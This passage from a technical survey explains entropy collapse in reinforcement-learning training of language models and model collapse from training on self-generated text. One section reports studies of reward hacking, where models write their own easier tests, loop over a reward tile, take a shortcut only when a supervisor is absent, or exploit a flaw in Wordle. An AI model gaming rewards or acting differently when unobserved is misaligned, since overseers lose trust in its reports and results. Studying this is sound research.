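For instance, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 6% at an entropy of 1, 27% at 0.5 and 38% at 0.1. The ceiling is 40%, so a model at an entropy of 0.1 can gain only two more percentage points, however long it trains.

Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200. Given the entropy at each step, the predictions were typically off by about one percentage point. Their forecasts of final accuracy were typically off by 0.5 points in maths and 1.9 in coding.

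But a close fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't prove that a model has to give up entropy to become more accurate. Both change steadily during training, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still improves.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped at first, then returned to around that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, kept rising. Accuracy eventually exceeded that of an ordinary run, whose entropy had collapsed and whose accuracy had levelled off.

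The ceiling is therefore better understood as a prediction for training without entropy control than as a limit on what the model can learn. Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, since researchers using other models or training data have seen different entropy patterns.

### Clipping lowers entropy even when rewards are random

If rewards are independent of the answers, advantage can't correlate with probability, so the first-order formula predicts no change in entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the answer checker with a coin toss. Entropy still fell in small models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

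Clipping makes the model less random because it mainly blocks increases in the probability of rare tokens, which would have raised entropy. The upper limit is 1.2 times a token's probability before the update. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%.

The lower limit, by contrast, protects entropy because it mainly stops rare tokens in penalised answers from becoming even rarer. In these experiments, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, so entropy fell overall.

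This explanation depends on one next token usually being much more likely than the others. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training, and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. Park and colleagues also ran the coin-toss training on a model whose random initial parameters made all tokens about equally likely. Its entropy changed by less than 0.0001 during the run, even with much tighter limits.

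They then measured each limit's effect separately under real rewards. Starting from Qwen2.5-3B models at several stages of training, they gave each model one ordinary update and made four copies of the result. The copies then received a second update from the same data, with both limits, only the upper, only the lower, or neither. On average, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 in that update, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. These changes are small, but training repeats such updates many times.

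Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in full training runs. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented the collapse, while relaxing the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 made it worse.

Real rewards also lower entropy independently of clipping, as the covariance account predicts. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose with random rewards but still fell with real ones.

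The coin-toss result may also help to explain why other researchers had found that random rewards improved the maths scores of Qwen models. Park and colleagues suggest that such training mainly makes a model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often, which helps if those answers are often right. But the earlier gains were mostly limited to Qwen, while entropy also fell in Llama and OLMo models, so lower entropy doesn't guarantee better answers.

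### Repeated updates and rounding errors

Entropy also depends on how many updates developers make from each batch. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on competition maths and on AppWorld, a set of tasks that require using software tools. They compared GRPO, which went through each batch twice in small portions, with RLOO, a simpler method that made one update and then collected new answers. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO lost considerably less.

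GRPO and RLOO differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates. Jin and colleagues varied only that number, from one to four per batch. More updates sped up both the fall in entropy under the usual limits and the rise caused by the higher upper limit, so repeated updates amplify whichever trend is already present.

Less varied training questions also led to lower entropy. Jin and colleagues trained models on question sets of equal size, one drawn at random and one chosen to contain questions more similar to one another. In all but one comparison, the model trained on the more similar questions ended with lower entropy.

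A less obvious cause is rounding. Many training programs store the logarithms of token probabilities in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, and BF16 numbers of that size are about 0.03 apart. GRPO calculates its ratio as

r = exp(log of new probability − log of old probability)

so for a token with a probability of 1%, rounding alone can change r by about 3%.

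These errors raise r on average. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in the exponent multiply r by 1.105 and 0.905, which average to 1.005. Petrenko and colleagues prove this upward bias for BF16 rounding. As a result, rewarded tokens reach the upper limit too early and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late. Both changes lower entropy, for the reasons that Park and colleagues give.

Petrenko and colleagues fixed the rounding and also switched training to FP16, a format with more digits but a smaller range. They tested these changes on AppWorld with DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, which should help preserve entropy. Entropy still collapsed under DAPO before the changes, but rose rapidly after them.

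Petrenko and colleagues changed both things in that comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from biased clipping. FP16 also reduces mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. Still, they conclude that some reported cases of entropy collapse may have been caused by numerical precision rather than the training method.

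### When lower entropy is simply learning

Petrenko and colleagues point out that concentrating probability on correct choices directly increases the expected reward, so successful training should reduce entropy somewhat.

In the quadratic example, we can separate this effect from that of the loop. As accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.35. It would still have fallen to 0.61 if the two correct methods had kept their original ratio of three to one. So a little over half of the fall comes from giving up wrong answers, and the rest comes from favouring one correct method over another that is equally good.

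Entropy alone can't provide such a breakdown for a real training run. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger of two models solved 71% of the problems on a standard maths test. The best method in the comparison reached 77%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes some low-entropy runs as productive and advises developers to read entropy together with test results.

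One warning sign is growing confidence in wrong answers. Before training, the model that Jin and colleagues studied generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Pushing entropy down further strengthened this effect, and an entropy bonus weakened it. If the model had only been learning which answers were right, its confidence in the wrong ones shouldn't have grown.

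Another sign is a fall in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model can become more accurate on average while losing the rare approaches that solved its hardest problems. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch, the model earned more reward on its training questions, but its average accuracy on similar test questions rose by less than one percentage point and its pass@64 fell. Park and colleagues trained a model with 15 combinations of clipping limits and found that higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

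The loss can also go unnoticed until the model has to learn something new. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on maths and then on AppWorld, and also tested the opposite order. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task much less well than models trained with methods that had preserved it. The researchers attribute this to a loss of exploration. If they are right, this is a form of lock-in, because the model rarely produces the unfamiliar attempts that could earn a reward, and training then has little to reinforce.

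## Do entropy bonuses and similar controls keep a language model exploring?

Developers have tried to stop entropy collapse at almost every step of a training round. Each control in the table changes one step. (A rollout is an answer that the model samples during training.)

| Control | Step | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rollout temperature | Sampling | The model samples its training answers from a flatter distribution |
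| Entropy bonus | Objective | Training maximises reward plus entropy |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | Update | Tokens in better-than-average answers count for less |
| Clip-Cov | Update | Training skips a few tokens |
| KL-Cov | Update | A penalty holds back changes to a few tokens |
| Higher upper limit | Clipping | Rare tokens in good answers can gain more probability |

Most of these controls do raise entropy. Their effect on average accuracy is usually small and differs between studies, while pass@k benefits more often.

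### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

As in the bandit case, the best policy under a fixed bonus of αH is a softmax of the rewards with T = α. But a language model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every position, which in the Qwen models means about 150,000 tokens. Suppose one token is right and earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The best policy gives the right token a probability of

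exp(1/α) / (exp(1/α) + 149,999)

At α = 0.05 this is 99.97%, at 0.07 it is 91%, and at 0.1 it is 13%. With just two options, it would still be above 99.99% at α = 0.1. Even at 99.97%, a 1,000-token text has a 27% chance of containing at least one stray token.

The bonus also favours meaningless variety. Suppose the model puts all its probability on one token, then moves 1% of it elsewhere. If the 1% goes to one sensible alternative, entropy rises by 0.056. If it is spread evenly over the vocabulary, entropy rises by 0.175, so the bonus is about three times as large.

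The useful range of coefficients is narrow. Jin and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 eased the collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while 0.002 made entropy keep rising later in training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to move through small grid worlds described in text. A coefficient of 0.01 barely changed what the models learned, and 0.1 made their output incoherent. The right value therefore depends on the task and the training setup.

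One likely reason for the instability is that the entropy bonus acts on every token in every update, while the reward changes the model only when answers to the same question get different scores.

### Adjusting the pressure during training

An adaptive bonus replaces the fixed coefficient with a rule. The developer chooses a target entropy δ and a step size β, and at each training step k:

- if entropy is below δ, the coefficient is c(k), and c then rises by β
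- otherwise the coefficient is 0, and c falls by β

The pressure therefore grows as long as entropy stays too low. This bonus kept accuracy rising in the run by Jin and colleagues described earlier, where the target was the model's starting entropy of 0.37. Lowering the target to 0.2 reduced average accuracy on five maths tests from 45.4% to 43.1%. With this rule, the developer doesn't have to guess a coefficient but still has to choose a target.

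Jin and colleagues also tested a control that works without a bonus. They had found that training only on tokens with an advantage of zero or more reduced entropy to 0.015, while training only on tokens with an advantage of zero or less left it at 0.88. They attribute this to the model sampling common tokens most often, so that rewards make those tokens still more common. As shown earlier, that effect alone averages out. Clipping probably contributes, because rewarded tokens can be clipped only at the upper limit, which lowers entropy, and penalised tokens can be clipped only at the lower limit, which raises it.

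Their method, positive-advantage reweighting, multiplies the updates for rewarded tokens by a weight λ between 0 and 1. They tried three ways of setting it:

- In the staged schedule, λ is 0 for the first half of training and then rises steadily to 1.
- In the epoch schedule, λ rises from 0 to 1 over successive passes through the data.
- In the entropy-guided version, λ falls by 0.05 whenever entropy is below 0.2 and rises by 0.05 otherwise.

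Under both schedules, entropy rose at first and then declined. The entropy-guided version kept entropy near 0.2 and had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, but its 45.7% was only slightly above ordinary GRPO's 45.0%.

### Holding back a few tokens

In experiments by Jin and colleagues, raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28 prevented the collapse but left entropy at 0.54, well above its starting level. This control sets no target for entropy, so entropy can drift.

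The higher limit also does nothing if the developer makes only one update per batch, because the ratio r is still 1 when the model learns from each answer, so no token can reach the limit. This probably explains why entropy can collapse even with the higher limit, as it did in a 2026 experiment on reheating discussed below.

Cui and colleagues designed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov to act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance behind the fall in entropy. The contribution of a sampled token i is

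c(i) = (log p(i) − average log p) · (A(i) − average A)

where p(i) is the token's probability, A(i) is its advantage, and the averages run over the batch. A positive contribution lowers entropy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out how the two methods differ. Clip-Cov randomly picks a small share of the tokens whose contributions lie in a chosen range, and sets their updates to zero. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by contribution and penalises changes to the top few. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

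Common tokens in good answers do not make extreme contributions to the covariance. Suppose log p averages −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with a probability near 100% in an answer with an advantage of +1.73 contributes 0.3 × 1.73 = 0.52. A token with a probability of 1% in an answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes (−4.6 + 0.3) × (−0.58) = 2.5. *What Broke & Why* sets Clip-Cov's range from 1 to 5, which would include only the second token.

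Measurements in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* support this. In wrong answers, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of all positive contributions, depending on the model and training method, compared with 5% to 18% in correct answers. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov therefore seem to work much like the lower clipping limit, by stopping training from making unusual tokens even rarer when they appear in wrong answers.

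verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library verl, gives the results that Cui and colleagues obtained on seven maths tests:

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The gains were largest for the 32B model on the hardest tests. KL-Cov raised its accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8% on AIME 2024 and from 16.2% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. Raising the upper limit increased accuracy almost as much on AIME 2024, to 35.6%, but reduced it on the easier MATH-500 test from 84.2% to 77.2%. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high.

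Clip-Cov also worked outside maths. In *What Broke & Why*, it kept entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 while a model learned to act as an agent, after several other controls had failed. That run skipped only about 2 in every 10,000 tokens.

### Average accuracy and pass@64 respond differently

Jin and colleagues compared many controls on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows their results on five maths tests, with 64 sampled answers per question. In the first column, "limits" are the bounds on the ratio r.

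| Method | Final entropy | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Limits of 0.8 and 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Limits of 0.72 and 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Limits of 0.88 and 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
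| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Random skipping of rewarded tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Across all the methods in the comparison, including some not shown here, runs that ended with entropy below 0.02 had a pass@64 between 67.7% and 71.3%, while runs that ended above 0.1 had a pass@64 between 72.0% and 75.8%. Above 0.1, pass@64 did not rise further with entropy. Average accuracy covered nearly the same range in both groups, from 42.3% to 45.5% in the low-entropy runs and from 42.7% to 45.7% in the high-entropy runs.

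Some simple methods did nearly as well as the special controls. Making one update per batch gave the same pass@64 as KL-Cov but requires more sampling per update. Skipping a small random share of rewarded tokens gave almost the same average accuracy as Clip-Cov, though Clip-Cov had a higher pass@64. This raises some doubt about whether selecting tokens carefully matters for accuracy.

These results are less favourable to Clip-Cov and KL-Cov than those of Cui and colleagues, who invented both methods. Neither method had higher average accuracy than GRPO with four updates per batch. The main evidence for a large gain is therefore the inventors' own comparison on a 32B model. Others used smaller models, which may benefit less.

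The variety of the training questions also affected pass@64 more than average accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained one model on about 17,000 questions and another on 616 that were similar to one another. The second model had slightly higher average accuracy (45.1% against 44.1%) but lower pass@64 (69.6% against 74.4%), and its entropy had fallen to 0.024.

Higher entropy goes with better results on some tasks but not on others. The table gives rank correlations between entropy and performance. A correlation of 1 means that models with higher entropy always did better, and −1 means that they always did worse.

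| Test | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (maths) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

The controls had a downside on coding tests, though all of these models trained only on maths. GRPO with four updates per batch raised coding accuracy from 3.6% to 12.4%, while Clip-Cov raised it only to 7.9% and the higher upper limit to 5.9%. This may be because the tests sampled answers at a temperature of 1, and a single stray token can break a program. Testing the same models at a lower temperature would show whether they had learned less or were making more random errors.

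Entropy controls had clearer benefits for variety and calibration. The variety of word sequences in a model's answers correlated strongly with its entropy, at 0.88 on average. The bonus also reduced the overconfidence described earlier, and reduced it more with a coefficient of 0.002 than with 0.001.

### Training at a higher temperature

Raising the rollout temperature makes the sampled answers more varied immediately, but the model can adapt to it. Suppose the training objective favours probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for three tokens. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce these probabilities at T = 1, but a model that both samples and learns at T = 2 needs scores of 4, 2 and 0. Running that model at T = 1 after training gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the higher training temperature has made it less random in ordinary use.

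In a generative adversarial network (GAN) for text, one network generates sentences and another learns to distinguish them from human ones. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, with the other network's score as its reward. An earlier paper had recommended a higher training temperature to make the sentences more diverse. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues tested this in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) by training 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature. The GANs trained at higher temperatures produced less diverse text afterwards. Caccia and colleagues recommend changing the temperature only when the finished model is in use.

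Today's language models are much larger and learn from different rewards, so the result may not fully apply to them. The model also adapts only if the update uses the higher temperature. If the model samples at T = 2 but the update calculates probabilities at T = 1, the scores don't have to grow in this way, and the model learns from answers that its ordinary distribution would produce less often.

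Recent results on rollout temperature are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that training on school maths problems helped much less at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.6. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) cites evidence that the best temperature varies between models and phases of training, and proposes a system that learns to choose the temperature while the model writes. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) also proposes learning the temperature, and reports consistent gains in maths.

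Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, try to train the effect of a higher temperature into the model. They train a model with DAPO until its entropy falls below 0.08, then pause reinforcement learning and train the model to imitate its own output distribution at T = 1.2, a process they call reheating. Once entropy rises above 0.12, reinforcement learning resumes at T = 1.

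In this process, a token with current probability q(i) has a target probability proportional to q(i)^(1/1.2). For instance, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have targets of 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. The model becomes less certain, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

They applied this to two Qwen3 models and measured the average result on five sets of maths problems:

| After the collapse | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 | 8B accuracy | 8B pass@8 |
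|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAPO | 29.4% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.6% |
| Rollouts at T = 1.2 | 30.9% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| Reheating | 31.5% | 46.1% | 36.6% | 54.7% |

DAPO with an entropy bonus of 0.001 reached average accuracies of 29.9% and 35.4% on the two models. A version of the learned temperature from *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* did worse than a fixed temperature of 1.2 on both. Reheating was the best method overall, but it was less than one percentage point more accurate than sampling at a fixed 1.2, and it added 15% to 17% to the training time.

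The experiment doesn't directly test the adaptation that Caccia and colleagues found. But the models trained with a rollout temperature of 1.2 had a higher pass@8 than ordinary DAPO, even though the tests sampled their answers at a temperature of 1. Any such adaptation was therefore too weak to cancel the benefit.

During reheating, entropy rose slowly for about nine steps and then jumped, while accuracy stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that unusual openings had become likely enough for the model to sample, and that these led to text it hadn't explored before. Sampled answers typically first differed from the model's most likely answer at around the 57th token before the jump and around the 49th after it.

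Reheating has to stop in time. When Yang and colleagues continued it beyond about 16 steps, entropy grew out of control, reaching 2.5 by step 31. When they reheated a model that hadn't collapsed first, entropy rose from 0.8 to over 7 within 17 steps. The model learns to imitate a flatter version of its own probability distribution, so each step also makes the next target flatter. This creates a self-reinforcing loop in the opposite direction from collapse, towards random text.

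Reheating helped most when training data were scarce. With only 2,048 questions, ordinary DAPO became unstable and its reward began to fall after about 200 steps. After reheating, training stayed stable. Coding scores rose only slightly, from 83.5% to 84.3% on one test.

### Does entropy measure useful exploration?

How a model regains entropy can matter as much as how much it regains. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of reheating that, by their derivation, only raises entropy. It restored about as much entropy as the main version, but the 8B model's pass@8 ended at 50.1%, below the 51.6% for ordinary DAPO.

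For *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu developed a way to show where a model's entropy lies. For one question, the entropy over complete answers splits exactly into three parts:

H = H(outcome) + P(correct) · H(correct answers) + P(wrong) · H(wrong answers)

H(outcome) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct. The other two terms measure the variety among correct and wrong answers.

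In the earlier quadratic example, 80% of the answers are correct before training, split three to one between two methods. If we treat all the wrong answers as one option, the entropy is

0.50 + 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.95

When training has raised accuracy to 99%, it is

0.06 + 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.35

The outcome term fell from 0.50 to 0.06, as the developer wanted. Variety among correct answers also fell, from 0.56 to 0.30, which is a loss because both methods work. A drop in total entropy doesn't show how much of it comes from each.

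In real answers, the entropy of correct solutions includes differences in wording as well as in method. Yu, Li and Wu therefore group valid solutions by strategy and convert the entropy over strategies, H, into an effective number of strategies, exp(H). In the example, this number falls from 1.75 to 1.35, so the model keeps 77% of its original breadth.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 maths problems with six methods: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, and two other GRPO variants, EP-GRPO and GTPO. The methods ranked differently by accuracy than by entropy, and the accuracy ranking also changed with model size. Clip-Cov had the best average over five tests at 3B, and KL-Cov had the best at 7B.

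In the clearest case, GTPO's 7B model scored 71.0% on MATH500 despite the near-zero entropy described earlier, almost the same as GRPO's 71.8%. But the model had lost some variety. Its pass@64 was 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% before training, and it retained 86% of its effective number of strategies.

Higher entropy can also reflect confusion. In all the models, entropy per token was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. This could be partly because models give more wrong answers to hard questions, so Yu, Li and Wu also compared correct and wrong answers to the same questions. The difference remained in all 12 trained models and was statistically clear in 10.

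Yu, Li and Wu found that every trained model whose breadth of strategy they could measure had lost some of it, and that models that kept more tended to have a higher pass@64. The correlation was 0.81 across six 3B models and 1.0 across five 7B models. Because there were so few models, they treat the correlation only as a lead for further research.

An entropy control doesn't guarantee that training can recover from a bad state. In one run, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, and stayed near zero. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600, with no explanation of the difference.) The model's responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

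When every answer to a question fails, the model learns nothing from the reward, and Clip-Cov has no covariance to act on. This is lock-in by the definition used here, although it began under a method designed to preserve exploration.

These experiments used one random seed, one family of models and only the 3B and 7B sizes. Some tests were also very small. AIME has 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. The accuracy rankings are therefore uncertain, but the argument that total entropy mixes different things doesn't depend on them.

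Researchers disagree about how developers should manage entropy. Cui and colleagues argue that a model uses up entropy as it gains accuracy, so preserving entropy leaves room for further improvement. The gains from reheating support this view, as does the earlier finding that models with collapsed entropy learned a second task less well. Yu, Li and Wu consider entropy an ambiguous indicator and argue that developers should not maximise or minimise it as a general rule.

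The evidence supports a limited version of the resource view. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, very low entropy coincided with a lower pass@64, so it is a useful warning sign. But entropy above about 0.1 brought no further gain and coincided with worse coding results. Pass@k and the number of distinct correct strategies measure more directly whether a model still has useful alternatives, though they take more computation.

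### Exploration under a flawed reward

Exploration has been useful so far because the checking program rewards correct answers. If a model can get wrong answers accepted, reinforcement learning strengthens those too, which is called reward hacking. More exploration could then help the model find a correct solution, but it could also help it find the exploit sooner.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides some evidence that exploits appear sooner. The study recorded 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models learned to solve programming problems. In most of the runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own, easier test instead of a working solution. The main measure was the onset of hacking, the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its sampled answers.

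Sampling more answers per question could lead training to reinforce cheating sooner. If a model cheats in 0.5% of its answers, a group of 16 contains at least one cheating answer 8% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 27% of the time. A successful cheat among failed answers has a large positive advantage, so training reinforces it.

Deng and colleagues varied the number of samples but not the temperature or an entropy bonus. A higher temperature could have the same effect as taking more samples if it makes exploits more likely, but it could also make honest solutions more or less common. Starting with easy problems tended to bring the onset forward, while choosing the order of the problems with a simulator delayed it by 97% on average. A model that cheated more before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner.

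Çağatan and Zhao tested controls on exploration directly and found that they didn't prevent the exploits. In one of their grid worlds, Boat Race, an agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles. The trained models instead moved back and forth over a single arrow. In another, Absent Supervisor, the designers never want the agent to take a shortcut, but they penalize it only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut.

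These strategies persisted with an entropy bonus of 0.01. Prompts that encouraged exploration made the model try more routes in Absent Supervisor, but it still adopted the shortcut after finding it. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models settle on an easy source of reward before they discover the safe behaviour.

That explanation fits Boat Race better than Absent Supervisor. In Boat Race, the model earned about 22 points by going back and forth, but it could have earned about 50 under the same flawed reward by completing laps. It was stuck on the lower-scoring option, and the right kind of exploration could have freed it. An entropy bonus varies single tokens, but completing a lap requires the model to keep to a new route for many moves.

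In the Absent Supervisor environment, the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent, so a learner that had tried both routes a thousand times would still choose it. Exploration can't correct this, just as it couldn't correct a recommender that had learned a taste in its users that it helped create, so the designers would have to change the reward.

Exploration also comes before exploitation when a model isn't training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests in which language models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. A hidden flaw let them cheat. It often took several games for the models that cheated to discover the flaw, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Their parameters didn't change, so the loop ran through the record of past games.

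A model rewarded for exploration may pursue variety and neglect the problem, because on hard problems a different answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that gives models extra reward for varied answers and includes safeguards against this. The safeguards favour diverse solutions early in training and rely more on what the model has learned later.

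## What happens when a model is trained on its own samples?

A language model can also lose variety without any reward, through drift, the accumulated effect of sampling noise. This can happen when developers train each version of a model to imitate a batch of text written by the previous version.

### Fair draws still remove variety

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) describes this loop with the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model from population genetics. In each generation, the current model produces n independent samples, and the next model gives each option a probability equal to its share of those samples.

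Let D be the probability that two independent draws from a model differ. For a 60:40 split between two options, D is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. To see what one generation does to D, take two draws from the new model. With probability 1/n, both copy the same item in the batch, so they can't differ. Otherwise they copy two separate items, which were independent draws from the old model and differ with probability D. On average, therefore,

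new D = (1 − 1/n) · D

With 100 samples per generation, D halves in about 69 generations. With 10,000 samples, it takes about 6,900.

Averaged across many runs, each option's probability stays the same, so an option that starts at 60% still averages 60% after 1,000 generations. But with 100 samples per generation, almost every run has only one option left by then, and in 60% of the runs it is the option that started at 60%. This loss of variety is called drift, and random sampling alone causes it here, even though sampling might seem to protect variety.

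Trained networks don't copy their data as exactly as this model does. In Gilestro's experiments, two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the model predicts. An image generator lost variety faster because it concentrated on its most common outputs, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro reproduced this faster loss by adding a temperature below 1 to the model's copying step.

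### Temperature adds a steady push

If developers sample the training text at a temperature T, and the next model learns the resulting proportions exactly, each generation changes the odds between two options as follows:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

The table applies this to a 60:40 split, with batches so large that drift is negligible.

| Generation | T = 0.8 | T = 1 | T = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
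| 1 | 62:38 | 60:40 | 58:42 |
| 5 | 78:22 | 60:40 | 53:47 |
| 10 | 98:2 | 60:40 | 51:49 |
| 20 | over 99.99% for the leader | 60:40 | 50:50 |

A temperature above 1 preserves both options but loses the information that one should be more common. Only T = 1 keeps the proportions right on average, and even then they drift when batches are finite.

Keeping the old data slows this process but doesn't change its direction. In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) analyse a model that adds its samples to a growing dataset. With two options, this is an urn in which a colour with k balls has weight k^(1/T), so T = 0.5 gives the squared weights discussed earlier. By the condition given there, one option takes over when T is below 1, and the shares even out when T is above 1. At T = 1.25, a small deviation from an even split shrinks only as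 n^(−0.2), where n is now the size of the dataset, so a tenfold reduction again takes 100,000 times as much data.

For larger numbers of options, Marchi and colleagues prove that a high temperature can also leave the probabilities of some outputs stuck near zero while the rest become equally likely. At T = 1, nothing systematically pushes the model in any direction, but nothing pulls it back either, so even very small training errors can add up if they always point the same way.

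In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) tested the effect on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each run trained the model on its own output for nine generations, with the sampling temperature held fixed. The table compares the last generation with the starting model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text.

| Training temperature | Number of different words | Perplexity on real text |
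|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | 11.6 times as high |
| 0.90 | −87% | 7.8 times |
| 1.00 | −43% | 3.8 times |
| 1.10 | +85% | 8.1 times |
| 1.25 | +172% | 45 times |
| 1.50 | +248% | 110 times |

Sampling at T = 1 did the least damage, as the odds calculation would suggest, but the damage was still considerable. It hardly showed in the entropy of the word frequencies, which rose by only 0.08 bits. The model lost rare words, which lowers entropy, but it also used common words less often, which raises it. The word "the", for instance, fell from 4.9% of the text to 1.8%.

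Developers therefore can't repair a narrowed model just by raising the temperature until its entropy matches that of the training data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 1.9 achieved this match, but the resulting text fitted the training data worse than real text did.

### How fast must the batches grow?

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, in which each generation moves the model's parameters by a random step. Larger batches reduce drift by making the steps smaller, and the paper examines how fast batch size must grow to keep the total error bounded over an unlimited number of generations.

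Their simplest example is a model that estimates the average of data with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate from n samples adds an error with variance 1/n, and errors from successive generations accumulate:

total variance = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

Here n₀ is the number of real samples and the later terms are the sizes of the synthetic batches. Starting from 100 real samples, the typical error, in standard deviations of the original data, is:

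| Size of synthetic batch t | After 100 generations | After 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 100 × t | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 100 × t² | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100 × 2^t | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The error grows without limit if batches stay constant, and also, though extremely slowly, if they grow in proportion to t. Xu and colleagues prove for a broad class of models that if the estimates are unbiased, growth slightly faster than proportional, as t^(1+s) for some s above 0, is enough to keep the error bounded. If the estimates have a substantial bias, the batches must grow faster still. The threshold matters less over a limited run. In the table, proportional growth keeps the error to a third of a standard deviation after 10,000 generations.

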